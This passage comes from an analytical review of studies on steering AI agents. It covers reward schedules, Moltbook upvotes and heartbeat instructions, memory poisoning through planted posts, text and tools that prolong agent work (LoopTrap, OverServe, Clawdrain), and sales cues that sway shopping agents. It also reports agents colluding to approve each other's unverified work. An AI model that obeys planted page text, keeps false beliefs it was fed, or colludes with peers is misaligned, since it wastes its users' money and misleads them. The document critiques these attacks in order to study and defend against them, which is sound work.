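Neither study can show that the unpredictable rewards people associate with slot machines keep an agent going for longer than predictable ones, because neither compared the two. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, every machine paid at random with the same 30% chance, and only the prompt and the agent's control over the bet changed. Dubedy's machines differed in average payoff, but they all paid at random too.

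A direct test would keep the average payoff equal and vary only how predictable it is. For half of the agents, every fifth call to a search tool would return something useful, while for the others each call would have a 20% chance of doing so. After a hundred calls, the tool would stop returning anything useful, and the experimenter would count how many more calls each agent made. The reward could also be money, an upvote or praise.

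As with the database described earlier, which answered one query in ten at random, an unbiased agent would also persist for longer after random rewards. With the regular tool, a fifth failure in a row is enough to show that it has stopped working. With the random one, suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the tool has stopped working, and gives up once it is 90% sure. The odds that the tool still works begin at 9 to 1, and each failure multiplies them by 0.8. They have to fall to 1 to 9:

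9 × 0.8^k ≤ 1/9, so k ≥ 19.7

The unbiased agent therefore gives up after 20 failures instead of five. Only persistence beyond 20 would suggest a bias. A simpler control is to tell some agents truthfully that the tool has stopped working. If they believe this, they have no reason to call the tool again, whichever pattern they saw before.

*Intermittent Reinforcement and the Persistence of Behavior* (2010) describes a similar experiment by economists, in which people did a real task and decided when to quit. The experiment paid one group in every period, another in one period out of three on a fixed schedule, and the last in one out of three at random. The last two groups were paid equally often, so comparing them isolates the effect of predictability. The design would be easy to adapt for agents.

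We found no published test of this kind on language-model agents. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) has a similar design. Three small models repeatedly called a tool that failed at random, at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. Mao notes that this resembles Skinner's reinforcement schedules, but also that the models received no reward and could not choose whether to continue. The study measured how the models explained the failures.

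In newer models, a rewarded habit can outlast its reward. Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that pairs of agents often kept approving each other's unverified work after learning that the rewards for it had ended. They stopped once the researcher wiped their memory. The experiment did not compare predictable with unpredictable rewards, so it does not show whether the pattern of past rewards affects how long the habit lasts.

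An agent also has to notice a pattern before the pattern can affect it. GPT-4.1 gave Dubedy's 50% machine an average fairness score of 60 out of 100 and the 35% machine 54, and when it played the poor persona, its estimate of the risk hardly changed over 50 rounds. A model that responds so weakly to how often a machine pays may not respond to whether the payments come regularly. A site owner could easily make rewards unpredictable, for example by issuing discount codes at random, but there is no evidence yet that this would keep an agent on the site longer than a regular discount would.

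## Upvotes and return visits on a social network for agents

Since January 2026, AI agents have had a social network, Moltbook, that offers them attention, as social media does for people. The site resembles Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote, while people are supposed only to watch. Two large studies disagree about whether upvotes change what the agents do. The evidence for an effect is weak, because agents that ignored votes could have produced similar figures. The agents return to the site because their operators installed instructions to check it on a schedule.

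### How agents join and return

Many of the agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw brings them to the site. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. To join Moltbook, the owner installs a file that instructs the agent to add an item to this checklist. The new item has the agent fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow the instructions in it. A person then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. On each visit, the agent reads the feed and may comment or write a post. Votes on its contributions add up to a public score called karma.

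The operator has to agree only once, and Moltbook's owners can then change the second file at any time. On February 5, they shortened the interval between visits from about four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that followed the new file would go from about 6 visits a day to 48, and its operator would pay for the extra computing. This increase requires no cognitive bias in the agent, because the operator has let Moltbook's owners write part of its standing instructions. Anyone who took control of the site's server could also write those instructions.

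Agents stop returning to the site when they lose their connection to it. Around February 1, a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, and operators then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 75.4% of the agents that had seemed to run on their own did not reappear during the two weeks of the study.

Meta has since bought Moltbook, announcing the deal on March 10, according to Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's AI research unit, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Activity had already declined by then, after a burst in the site's second week (*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, 2026). Still, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues,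 2026) recorded about 20,400 posts on a typical day in March and April.

### Posting after a popular post

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public collections of Moltbook data, covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts between January 27 and February 28. For each agent that had received upvotes, the researchers found its most upvoted post and calculated what share of all its posts came later. They took a share above 50% as a sign that the reward had made the agent more active. The average was about 60% among agents with the most karma and fell steadily to about 35% among those with karma around 5. They conclude that agents respond strongly to social rewards.

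However, this share measures how early an agent's most popular post came, not how often the agent posts. Suppose an agent posts once a day for 30 days, and its third post gets the most votes. Then 27 of its 30 posts, or 90%, came after the most popular one, although the agent never changed its pace.

It also depends on how much an agent writes. If votes fall at random on an agent's n posts, the top post is equally likely to be in any position, and the expected share that follows it is

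(n − 1) / 2n

This gives 37.5% for an agent with 4 posts and 47.5% for one with 20. So the 35% is about what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts, and part of the rise towards 60% may be only because agents with more karma post more.

The site's history could push the average above 50%, though chance alone can't. Early posts had less competition. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% around February 5. If votes became scarcer in the same way, an agent's most popular post would tend to be an early one. Karma also accumulates, so agents that kept posting after an early success ended up with more of it than agents that stopped. Sorting by karma then puts agents with many later posts at the top, even if the early success didn't cause them to keep posting.

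Spam could have a similar effect. Commands for creating a digital token made up 57.2% of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data, including 356,389 on February 9 alone. If an agent had a popular post in January and later started posting these commands, almost all its posts would come after its "reward".

Regression to the mean is less of a problem here. A post with unusually many upvotes has usually had some luck, so the agent's next posts will tend to get fewer upvotes, but this doesn't make the agent post more often. Regression would matter in a study that compared posts per day before and after a highly upvoted post. Agents are more likely to write such a post during a busy period and would then slow down anyway, which could hide a real effect of upvotes.

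### Drifting from a persona

Feng and colleagues also scored how closely posts matched the description in an agent's profile, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Across 9,214 agents, the average score fell from 0.345 before the most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents had lower scores afterward.

That is a sizeable change, but the token commands could account for much of it. They don't resemble any agent's description, and Feng and colleagues do not report removing them. New agents also introduce themselves, so their earliest posts should match their descriptions best. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found such introductions among the five most common topics of heavily discussed posts. The agents may also have shown little persona to begin with. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with a randomly chosen agent's description, the median score was 0.49, higher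 than either average above. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because only one included comments.

If agents were seeking upvotes, their later posts should resemble their earlier posts that got the most upvotes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups (of ten, for example) and measured whether each group moved towards the best-rated 30% of the previous group and away from the worst-rated 30%. Then they shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled scores gave almost the same results, both centred on zero. This is good evidence that votes don't steer what agents write about, but the test doesn't cover how often they write.

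### People behind the accounts

Even if upvotes do affect how agents behave, the effect might come through their operators. 10a Labs describes how operators write the files that set an agent's personality, posting rules and schedule. An operator who liked a popular post could edit those files to get more like it, and the public data would look as if the agent had responded on its own.

Some people also prompt their agents to post, or post through the accounts themselves. Li estimated how common this was from the timing of posts, since an agent on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a perfectly regular agent scores 0. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1). Activity after the outage supports this reading. Irregular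 posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were watching over their agents.

But a script that runs in bursts can also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the timing of comments as well as posts by the 100 busiest agents still active in March. The timing was irregular for 99 of them, but their typical gaps of under four minutes suggest automation. Li's 54.8% therefore probably includes some unattended programs.

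A popular post also attracts comments, and an agent might stay active to answer them, but this seems to be rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the original poster never commented in 91.4% of threads with comments. Feng and colleagues counted only posts, so replies could not have raised their figure directly.

A researcher could settle the question by upvoting randomly chosen posts and comparing how much their authors and other agents write afterwards. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) reports a similar experiment with people on Reddit, in which some users received awards. It found almost no change in the language of their contributions over the next 12 hours.

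*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) is the closest experiment on agents. Groups of 12 agents posted and voted for six rounds. Groups that saw a feed ranked by likes ended up with slightly more similar wording than groups that saw only the topic. The experiment can't separate the effect of the likes from the effect of the posts in the feed. It also can't show whether approval makes an agent post more, because every agent posted once per round.

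### Fast comments and uninformative votes

Zerhoudi and colleagues took a much bleaker view of Moltbook than Feng and colleagues did. They analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from January 27 to March 9 and concluded that the site has the form of a social network but does not function as one.

Part of their case is speed. Among posts that received comments, the median wait for the first one was 55 seconds, which they attribute to automated responders. Ordinary scheduled visits could be just as fast, however. If 15,000 agents each check the site every 30 minutes at different times, about eight arrive every second:

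15,000 / 1,800 seconds ≈ 8.3 per second

The content of the comments is better evidence. A program trained to recognise arguments detected no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they replied to.

Votes were scarce and gave readers little information. No one had upvoted 53.9% of posts or 97.3% of comments, and posts received only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes. A post's length had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.063), though length is a poor measure of quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues found virtually no correlation between an agent's karma and its number of followers (0.001), whereas *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a moderate one (0.43).

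None of this rules out Feng and colleagues' claim. A reward can encourage more of the same behaviour even if it doesn't reflect quality, as with slot machines, which pay out at random. But an agent can respond to a vote only if it reads the count, and neither study shows that agents read it.

### Changing the site's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes, then compared activity in the week before and the week after each one, though the period after the last change was only four days. The first change, a limit on comments, had no visible effect. The table shows a main result for each of the other five.

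| Date | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | Visits every 30 minutes, not every 4 hours | Posts with a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| February 8 | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions on first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| February 25 | Puzzle to solve before a post appears, looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
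| About March 1 | New checklist, with a warning not to post just because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

These shifts are large and sudden, but other events overlapped with them. The last change seems to have halved posting, but posting had more than doubled only days earlier and stayed above its level in the week before February 25 (12,176). Some of the fall may therefore be regression to the mean. The same concern applies to the cryptocurrency rule, because the week before it included the flood of token commands on February 9, so some of that drop would have happened anyway. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

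The limits on new agents raise a similar doubt. They allowed 20 comments and 3 posts, but the average number of comments per newcomer fell from about 29 to 0.4, while newcomers still wrote an average of 3.6 posts. Many of the agents that joined after February 8 may have only issued token commands.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice but carry out explicit steps in the checklist. Results from the March checklist support this only weakly. The checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. It also told agents to upvote, and the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. Four days may have been too short for these steps to take effect. The argument that scheduled visits produce engagement doesn't depend on these comparisons, because the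 schedule is written in the files.

### What background visits leave in memory

Each visit also exposes the agent to text from strangers. 10a Labs classified 1.48% of 228,684 posts as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords. An agent that read ten random posts on each of 48 daily visits would see about seven malicious posts a day.

Such text can affect the agent's later work for its user. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a private copy of Moltbook, using agents that ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. In that version, background visits and the user's conversation shared one context, so whatever the agent had read on the site was still in its context when the user next asked for something, even though the user had never seen it.

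The researchers planted posts with false information about software, investments and academic papers, then gave the agents related tasks. When a post seemed to come from a moderator and every comment agreed with it, the agents relied on it in 17% to 61% of their answers, depending on the agent's persona.

The false information reached later sessions only when the user asked the agent to save notes. The agents saved it in 27% to 91% of cases, depending on how explicit the request was. In a new session, it misled them in 18% to 76% of answers. Some of it still carried over when the researchers mixed the planted posts with ordinary ones.

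The planted posts didn't need to contain orders to influence the agents, so the technique differs from prompt injection. Agreement in the comments influenced the agents more than the author's status did. That could be conformity, but it is also reasonable to believe something because several independent people agree on it, and an agent may have no way to tell that one person wrote all the comments.

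## Text that keeps an agent from finishing

Moltbook could shorten the interval between visits because operators had let the site's owners write part of their agents' instructions. Most website owners have no such access, but they can publish text suggesting to a visiting agent that its work is incomplete. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such text on agents built on eight models and found that it more than doubled the average number of steps they took. Reminders of past effort worked about as well as plain claims that work remained, and the experiment can't show whether the agents were biased or were obeying an instruction.

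### How an agent decides that it has finished

Some tasks have an external check for completion, such as a program's tests or a manager's approval of a report. But according to Xu and colleagues, most agents in use stop when the model itself determines that it has reached the goal. Either the surrounding software prompts the model to check whether the task is done, or the model gives an answer instead of calling another tool.

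If an agent has just retrieved a page claiming that a reliable answer needs three more sources, that claim is directly relevant to the agent's decision about whether to stop.

However, the page's owner has to write such a claim without seeing the agent's work. In the attack that Xu and colleagues study, the owner knows roughly what kind of task the agent has, but can't read its instructions or react to what it does. Any statement on the page about the agent's progress is therefore a guess, and an agent that considered who wrote it would have good reason to ignore it.

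### Eight models and ten kinds of text

Xu and colleagues used 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require web searches and other tools. For one question, the agent must find the two members of ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian countries, whose capitals are furthest apart. For each question, they prepared ten texts, each using a different strategy, and inserted one at a time into the material the agent retrieved. They ran each question with each of its texts five times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

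The agents searched a simulated web, where software made up plausible search results and pages, so that broken links and changing websites could not affect the number of steps. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the extra steps might sometimes have improved them.

The main measure is step amplification. If an agent takes T steps without the added text and T′ steps with it,

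step amplification = T′ / T

The same step amplification can mean very different amounts of extra work. In one trial, GPT-4o needed two steps to name the largest ocean, and eight after reading a request to check its own checks. In another, it took 24 steps instead of six on the ASEAN question. Step amplification was 4 in both trials, but GPT-4o took six extra steps in the first and 18 in the second.

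The table shows the average, lowest and highest results for each strategy across the eight models. The categories come from Xu and colleagues.

| Strategy | Category | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the work so far | Reward | 2.71 | 1.38 | 4.37 |
| Imitation of a system message | Cognitive bias | 2.56 | 1.63 | 3.80 |
| Reminder of effort already spent (sunk cost) | Cognitive bias | 2.55 | 1.31 | 3.54 |
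| Moving coverage target | Progress | 2.51 | 1.11 | 4.57 |
| Claim that the work is nearly complete | Progress | 2.42 | 1.24 | 3.36 |
| Invented score to improve | Reward | 2.24 | 1.15 | 3.11 |
| Appeal to expert practice | Cognitive bias | 2.23 | 1.42 | 3.31 |
| Checks of earlier checks | Task structure | 2.12 | 0.94 | 3.86 |
| Series of further phases | Progress | 2.11 | 0.94 | 3.85 |
| Circular prerequisites | Task structure | 1.99 | 0.89 | 3.62 |

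The model mattered more than the strategy. Amplification, averaged over all ten strategies, was 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini, 3.36 for Grok-4, 3.08 for GPT-4o, 2.08 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.74 for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.73 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 1.31 for GLM-5. (One passage in the paper lists GPT-4o as the most affected and Gemini 3 Pro as the least, but a later passage matches these figures.) All eight models predate the current generation, and the newest, GLM-5, is from early 2026.

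Amplification also varied with the kind of question. An imitation system message had an average amplification of 3.58 on technology questions but only 1.68 on mathematics. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to how easily an agent can check its answer. That makes sense even for an unbiased agent, which has little reason to believe a page that suggests more work once it has verified a calculation. But although they list scientific research among the open-ended tasks that are more exposed, praise had an average amplification of only 1.68 on science questions, compared with 3.71 on history. Each category contained only eight to ten questions.

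### Bias or obedience

At first sight, sunk cost seems to work on agents, since a reminder of past effort multiplied their steps by 2.55. But the three strategies in the cognitive bias category did barely better than the three that only misstated the agent's progress:

Cognitive bias: (2.56 + 2.55 + 2.23) / 3 = 2.45

Progress: (2.51 + 2.42 + 2.11) / 3 = 2.35

Two of the three bias strategies also have simpler explanations. A fake system message can work because the agent mistakes text on the page for a message from its operator, which is ordinary prompt injection. An appeal to expert practice gives the agent a higher standard to meet, and an agent that accepts the standard will do more work.

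The sunk cost texts are hard to interpret because they combined a reminder of past effort with a warning that stopping would waste it and a request to finish the remaining checks. An agent could have continued because it obeyed the request or because it believed that checks remained. The same simpler explanations applied to the imaginary banner about a search that was 80% complete. All ten strategies included some request or standard that called for more work, so obedience could explain much of the effect in every row of the table.

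The best result was for praise, but it has the same problem, because the praise included encouragement to keep exploring. The praise also differs from the rewards that keep people at slot machines, because the attacker had to write it in advance and so could not make it depend on what the agent did.

One of the paper's examples shows how the two explanations can be confused. GPT-4o had to find a baseball player's number of at-bats in 1977, which normally took four steps. The added text combined a claim that the work was nearly complete with a request to re-check the totals game by game. The agent then searched for game-by-game records and took ten steps. Xu and colleagues say the claim exploited sunk-cost reasoning, but the agent was doing the check requested in the text.

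### The missing control

The comparison runs contained no added text. Without a neutral text of the same length, the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the message and how much from having unfamiliar material in the context. Even neutral text can change an agent's behavior, as when Xiao and Yu's record of irrelevant searches made Qwen3-Next switch less often.

The results for individual models suggest what a neutral text would have done. Kimi K2 Thinking took slightly fewer steps than normal after three of the ten strategies, so extra text alone does not seem to prolong its work. GPT-4o-mini took at least three times as many steps as normal with every strategy, with averages from 3.08 to 4.13. Its response seems to depend more on something the ten texts share, such as the request for more work or their mere presence, than on any particular psychological appeal.

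The best evidence for a more specific effect comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For this model, the sunk cost text had the highest amplification of any strategy, at 2.74, compared with 1.63 for the imitation system message. But the claim that the work was nearly complete reached 2.60, and the invented score reached 2.40. Claude may therefore have responded to the suggestion that its work fell slightly short, whether or not the text mentioned past effort.

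A better experiment would use four texts of equal length for each question: a neutral one, one with only the request for further checks, one with only a true statement about the effort already spent, and one with both. If the statement alone made agents continue longer than the neutral text did, a sunk cost effect would be a plausible explanation. If the statement had an effect only when added to the request, the agents might be treating it as a reason to take the request seriously.

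Xu and colleagues came closest to this comparison in a second experiment, where a language model that hadn't seen the list of strategies wrote texts to keep the agent from finishing. Average amplification was 2.55, the same as for the sunk cost texts in the first experiment. The match is only suggestive, because the new texts may still have contained psychological appeals and the two experiments followed different procedures. The second experiment does show that an attacker doesn't need a list of human biases.

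Relevance to the task seems to matter more. On the ASEAN question, a general text about coverage raised GPT-4o's steps only from six to seven. A text about the capitals and the distances between them raised the number to 24, as the agent searched site after site for a table of distances that the simulated search results mentioned but the pages never contained. The agent gave the same answer in both cases. The two texts also used different strategies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of relevance, but two other examples in the paper follow the same pattern. Across all tasks, an automated system that tailored its texts to the model and the question reached an average of 3.57 and a maximum of 25.

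### Figures that are too regular

Another reason to put little weight on the differences between strategies is that they barely vary from model to model. The sunk cost text had a higher amplification than the claim of near-completion on all eight models, by 4.9% to 5.6%. The imitation system message outperformed the appeal to expert practice on every model, by 14.7% to 14.9%. Separate experiments on models that otherwise behave so differently would be unlikely to produce such steady ratios, because chance alone should make them vary more.

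The figures for tokens, the small pieces of text that model providers bill for, are even more regular. Xu and colleagues report token amplification for six attack methods on eight models, and in all 48 cases it equals 1.10 times the step amplification, after rounding. Tokens per step normally vary across tasks and models, so real measurements would not give the same ratio every time.

The most likely explanation is that some of the published figures are calculated from others, although Xu and colleagues describe no such calculation. The example runs still show that added text can prolong an agent's work. But the small advantage of sunk cost over near-completion can't count as evidence that past effort had its own influence, and the averages need independent replication.

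### Prolonging work without appealing to a bias

Other attacks can greatly increase an agent's work with text that doesn't resemble a psychological appeal. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that companies provide to business customers, has the clearest example. In one task, an agent had to create a chat channel for a team. The customer also asked it to confirm that the staff directory had finished synchronizing, and supplied a tool for checking this. Because new updates kept arriving, the tool truthfully reported that synchronization was still pending. In all three repetitions, the agent made 200 calls instead of five, stopping only at the experiment's limit.

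Unlike the *LoopTrap* experiment, this one had controls that removed each condition in turn. When the agent had the tool but not the request, it never used the tool and stopped normally. It also stopped normally when it had the request but not the tool, and when it had both but synchronization had finished. The repeated checking therefore required the request, the tool and the unfinished status together.

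The agent had no false beliefs about the directory, and nobody had reminded it of past effort. A sensible agent would have checked a few times and then reported that synchronization was still under way. This agent wrongly treated an instruction to confirm something as an instruction to wait for it indefinitely. After a hundred checks, the accumulated effort might have become a further reason to continue, but the experiment doesn't test this, and that effort can't explain why the agent began to repeat itself.

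Yu and colleagues tested selected tasks from nine benchmarks on four main models, including Sonnet 5. The number of requests increased by a factor of up to 93.88. This is a maximum rather than a typical result, because they chose the combinations of tool and request that worked best, but it shows that models from 2026 can still fail to stop.

A tool can also hold back its result. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered tools so that they returned the requested information only after the agent had completed a pointless multi-stage procedure. Across six models, the agents wrote between 65.51 and 658.10 times as many tokens as before. Mistral Large, for example, went from 87 tokens per task to 57,255. The agents still completed most of their tasks. Following the procedure was reasonable for an agent that needed the information and knew of no other way to get it.

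The figure of 658 and the much smaller 2.33 in *LoopTrap* measure different things. Zhou and colleagues allowed about six tool calls per task, so most of the increase came from the amount of text the agent had to write in each call. The task also normally takes only 87 tokens, which makes a large multiple easier to reach.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar procedure in a full installation of OpenClaw, the program that many Moltbook agents use. The models read 2.74 to 16.40 times as many tokens. The increase was smaller partly because OpenClaw already loads a lot of text for an ordinary request. The models also found shortcuts. DeepSeek V4 Flash soon wrote a small program to produce the long sequences the procedure required, which reduced its own writing but not the repeated exchanges with the tool.

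Simpler methods can also make an agent use far more tokens. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report that an unprotected agent using Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 179,000 tokens per task in their tests. False error messages raised this to 218,000, while a single oversized tool result raised it to 913,000. The oversized result was only repetitive filler, so the extra tokens came from the agent rereading it in every later round.

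An attacker who can alter the user's request can prolong an agent's work without using a web page or tool. In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) reworded requests while keeping their meaning. This added between 0.9 and 3.6 tool calls on average and barely changed the agents' accuracy. The increase is modest, and most outsiders lack the access needed to cause it.

### Who pays and who gains

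Extra steps usually cost more than a proportional share of the original bill, because the model reads the earlier results again each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a simple formula for this. If the first call contains P tokens and each tool result adds T more, then N calls read a total of

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

Suppose the first call contains 5,000 tokens and each result adds 1,000. The model then processes 35,000 tokens over five calls and 126,000 over twelve, so 2.4 times as many calls require it to process 3.6 times as many tokens. Many providers charge less for text a model has processed recently, so the bill may rise by less than that.

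A single attack usually costs the operator little money. Dong and colleagues estimate from list prices that the most demanding version of their procedure raised the cost of a request from 2 cents to 29 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.8 to 2.3 cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cost rose from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent failed to return the expected result. The most expensive attacked session that Zhang and colleagues recorded cost $3.40, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a normal one. An operator with a thousand such requests a day would notice the cost, and a limit on steps or spending would cap the loss.

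Either the user or the company providing the agent may pay for the extra calls. Someone who runs OpenClaw on their own account pays directly, and also waits longer and uses up any quota. In the case Yu and colleagues studied, the customer pays a fixed subscription and the company pays for the extra calls, so the customer is the attacker. An attack can also slow other users' work. When Zhou and colleagues ran unrelated work on the same machines as the agents under attack, it ran at about half its normal speed.

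Most of these attacks earn the attacker nothing unless it charges for each call to its tool. A website that earns money from page views would benefit less than such a tool. In the ASEAN example, the agent spent most of its extra steps on a series of other websites, so the owner of the page with the added text would have gained little traffic. To profit as an engagement-maximizing site does, the owner would have to direct those steps to its own pages. Xu and colleagues counted the agents' steps but did not measure how many returned to the site that had prolonged the work.

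## Sales cues aimed at shopping agents

Sellers write the product descriptions that a shopping agent reads, so they can show it sales cues without any special access. Shops use many such cues on people, including limited stock, expiring offers, bestseller labels and expert endorsements. In recent experiments, popularity claims and endorsements often changed which product a language model chose, while scarcity claims had little effect on most models.

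These results don't by themselves show a humanlike bias. A true bestseller label is evidence about a product, and an agent that acts on a false one has believed a false claim. To show bias, a study would have to find that agents respond to cues that carry little or no information, such as the order of two products, or that they give a claim more weight than it would deserve if it were true.

### An unknown brand against a famous one

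Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products to a young man with oily skin. They first gave the models lists of ten products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. In each list, nine products had invented brand names and one came from a well-known brand such as CeraVe. The models recommended the known brand in all 670 valid trials.

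This preference worked mostly as a tiebreaker. In two-product comparisons, an invented brand with a rating 0.1 stars higher won 64% of the time, although Claude chose it only 22% of the time.

Chu and Hou then made the two products identical again and added a few sentences of sales text to the invented brand's description. The invented brand won about 4% of the time without such text. The table shows how often it won with each kind of sales text.

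| Cue | Content of the text | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Dermatologists helped develop it, and a clinical trial with 120 people confirmed that it works | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Social proof | Thousands of positive reviews, and 92% of users improved in four weeks | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Anchoring | Similar quality usually costs two to three times as much | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
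| Scarcity | Batches of 500 often sell out within days | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Loss aversion | Skin damage builds up without proper moisturizing, and this formula prevents it | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

Nearly all the successes of the last three cues were with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The cues almost never worked on Claude or Gemini.

The last row is a poor test of loss aversion. The text is a warning about skin damage, but the rival product had the same ingredients and should prevent the damage equally well, so a shopper who weighs losses heavily would have no reason to prefer the invented brand. A threat to withdraw a discount would have been closer to the usual meaning of loss aversion.

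Chu and Hou tried weaker and stronger wording only for authority and social proof. With a brief mention of dermatologists' input, the models chose the invented brand 12% to 15% of the time. An aggressive version citing a Stanford partnership, an award and a 97% recommendation rate raised GPT's figure to 92.5% and Gemini's to 100%, but Claude's fell from 55% to 8.8%. Claude also chose the brand less often, only 21.2% of the time, when the moderate authority and social proof texts appeared together. Chu and Hou suggest that the combination seemed too good to be true. The versions differ in content as well as strength, so a particular claim may have caused Claude's drop.

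The clinical trial was fictional, but a sensible shopper who believed it was real would prefer the product that had passed it. The prompt also told the models to base their choice partly on the description. Their mistake was to trust a seller's unsupported claim, and checking the claim against another source would correct that mistake.

### Why equal products exaggerate a cue's influence

When two products look the same, very weak evidence can decide the choice. Suppose a shopper thinks two pairs of headphones are equally likely to be the better one, and a true bestseller label raises the chance for one pair to 55%. If the prices are the same, the shopper should then choose the labelled pair every time. The label raises the chance of choosing that pair from 50% to 100%, even though it changes the shopper's belief by only five percentage points.

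*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much sales cues affect shopping agents' choices. The researchers' software, ABxLab, alters the pages of a simulated online shop before an agent reads them. Agents built on 17 models looked at two product pages and added the "best" product to the cart. On some pages, the researchers inserted one of ten short lines, such as a bestseller claim. For six of the models, the table shows how many percentage points the line added to a product's chance of being chosen.

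| Model | Ratings and prices differ | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

The effect on GPT-5 was four times as large when the products had the same rating and price as when ratings and prices could differ, which is the situation a seller would usually face.

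Thirty people faced the same choices, but only between products whose ratings and prices could differ. The inserted line moved their choices by 9.9 points. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure, but in this condition the line affected only 8 of the 17 models more than it affected people.

They also count a preference for higher ratings as a bias. A higher rating raised o4-mini's chance of choosing a product by 81.2 percentage points, compared with 5 for people. But relying on ratings was reasonable, because the task was to pick the best product and the agents had little other information. Their weak response to the size of a difference between products is harder to defend. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a larger saving had little further effect on their choices.

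Several of the inserted lines would matter to any shopper if they were true. The most effective was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. The second most effective was a buy-one-get-one-free offer, which is a real discount. One of the two scarcity lines included the instruction "Buy now!", so an agent that chose that product may have been following the instruction.

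### Putting a price on a cue

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how strong a cue is by making the agent pay for it. They show a model two products with the same specifications, rating and price, and add one sentence to the first product's description. Then they raise that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chooses it only half the time. The premium at that point is the cue's price-equivalent:

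price-equivalent = the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue at most 50% of the time

Each product carries the cue in half the trials and appears first in half the trials, so a preference for one product or position can't be mistaken for an effect of the cue.

For GPT-4o and headphones, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" had a price-equivalent of 12.9%. On a pair costing $129.99, this comes to

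0.129 × $129.99 = $16.77

By this estimate, GPT-4o would be as likely to recommend the labelled headphones at about $147 as the others at $130. The 12.9% figure combines results from six pairs of products, which ranged from 10% to more than 26%, so it is only a rough guide to any one pair.

| Sentence added to the description | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
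| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |

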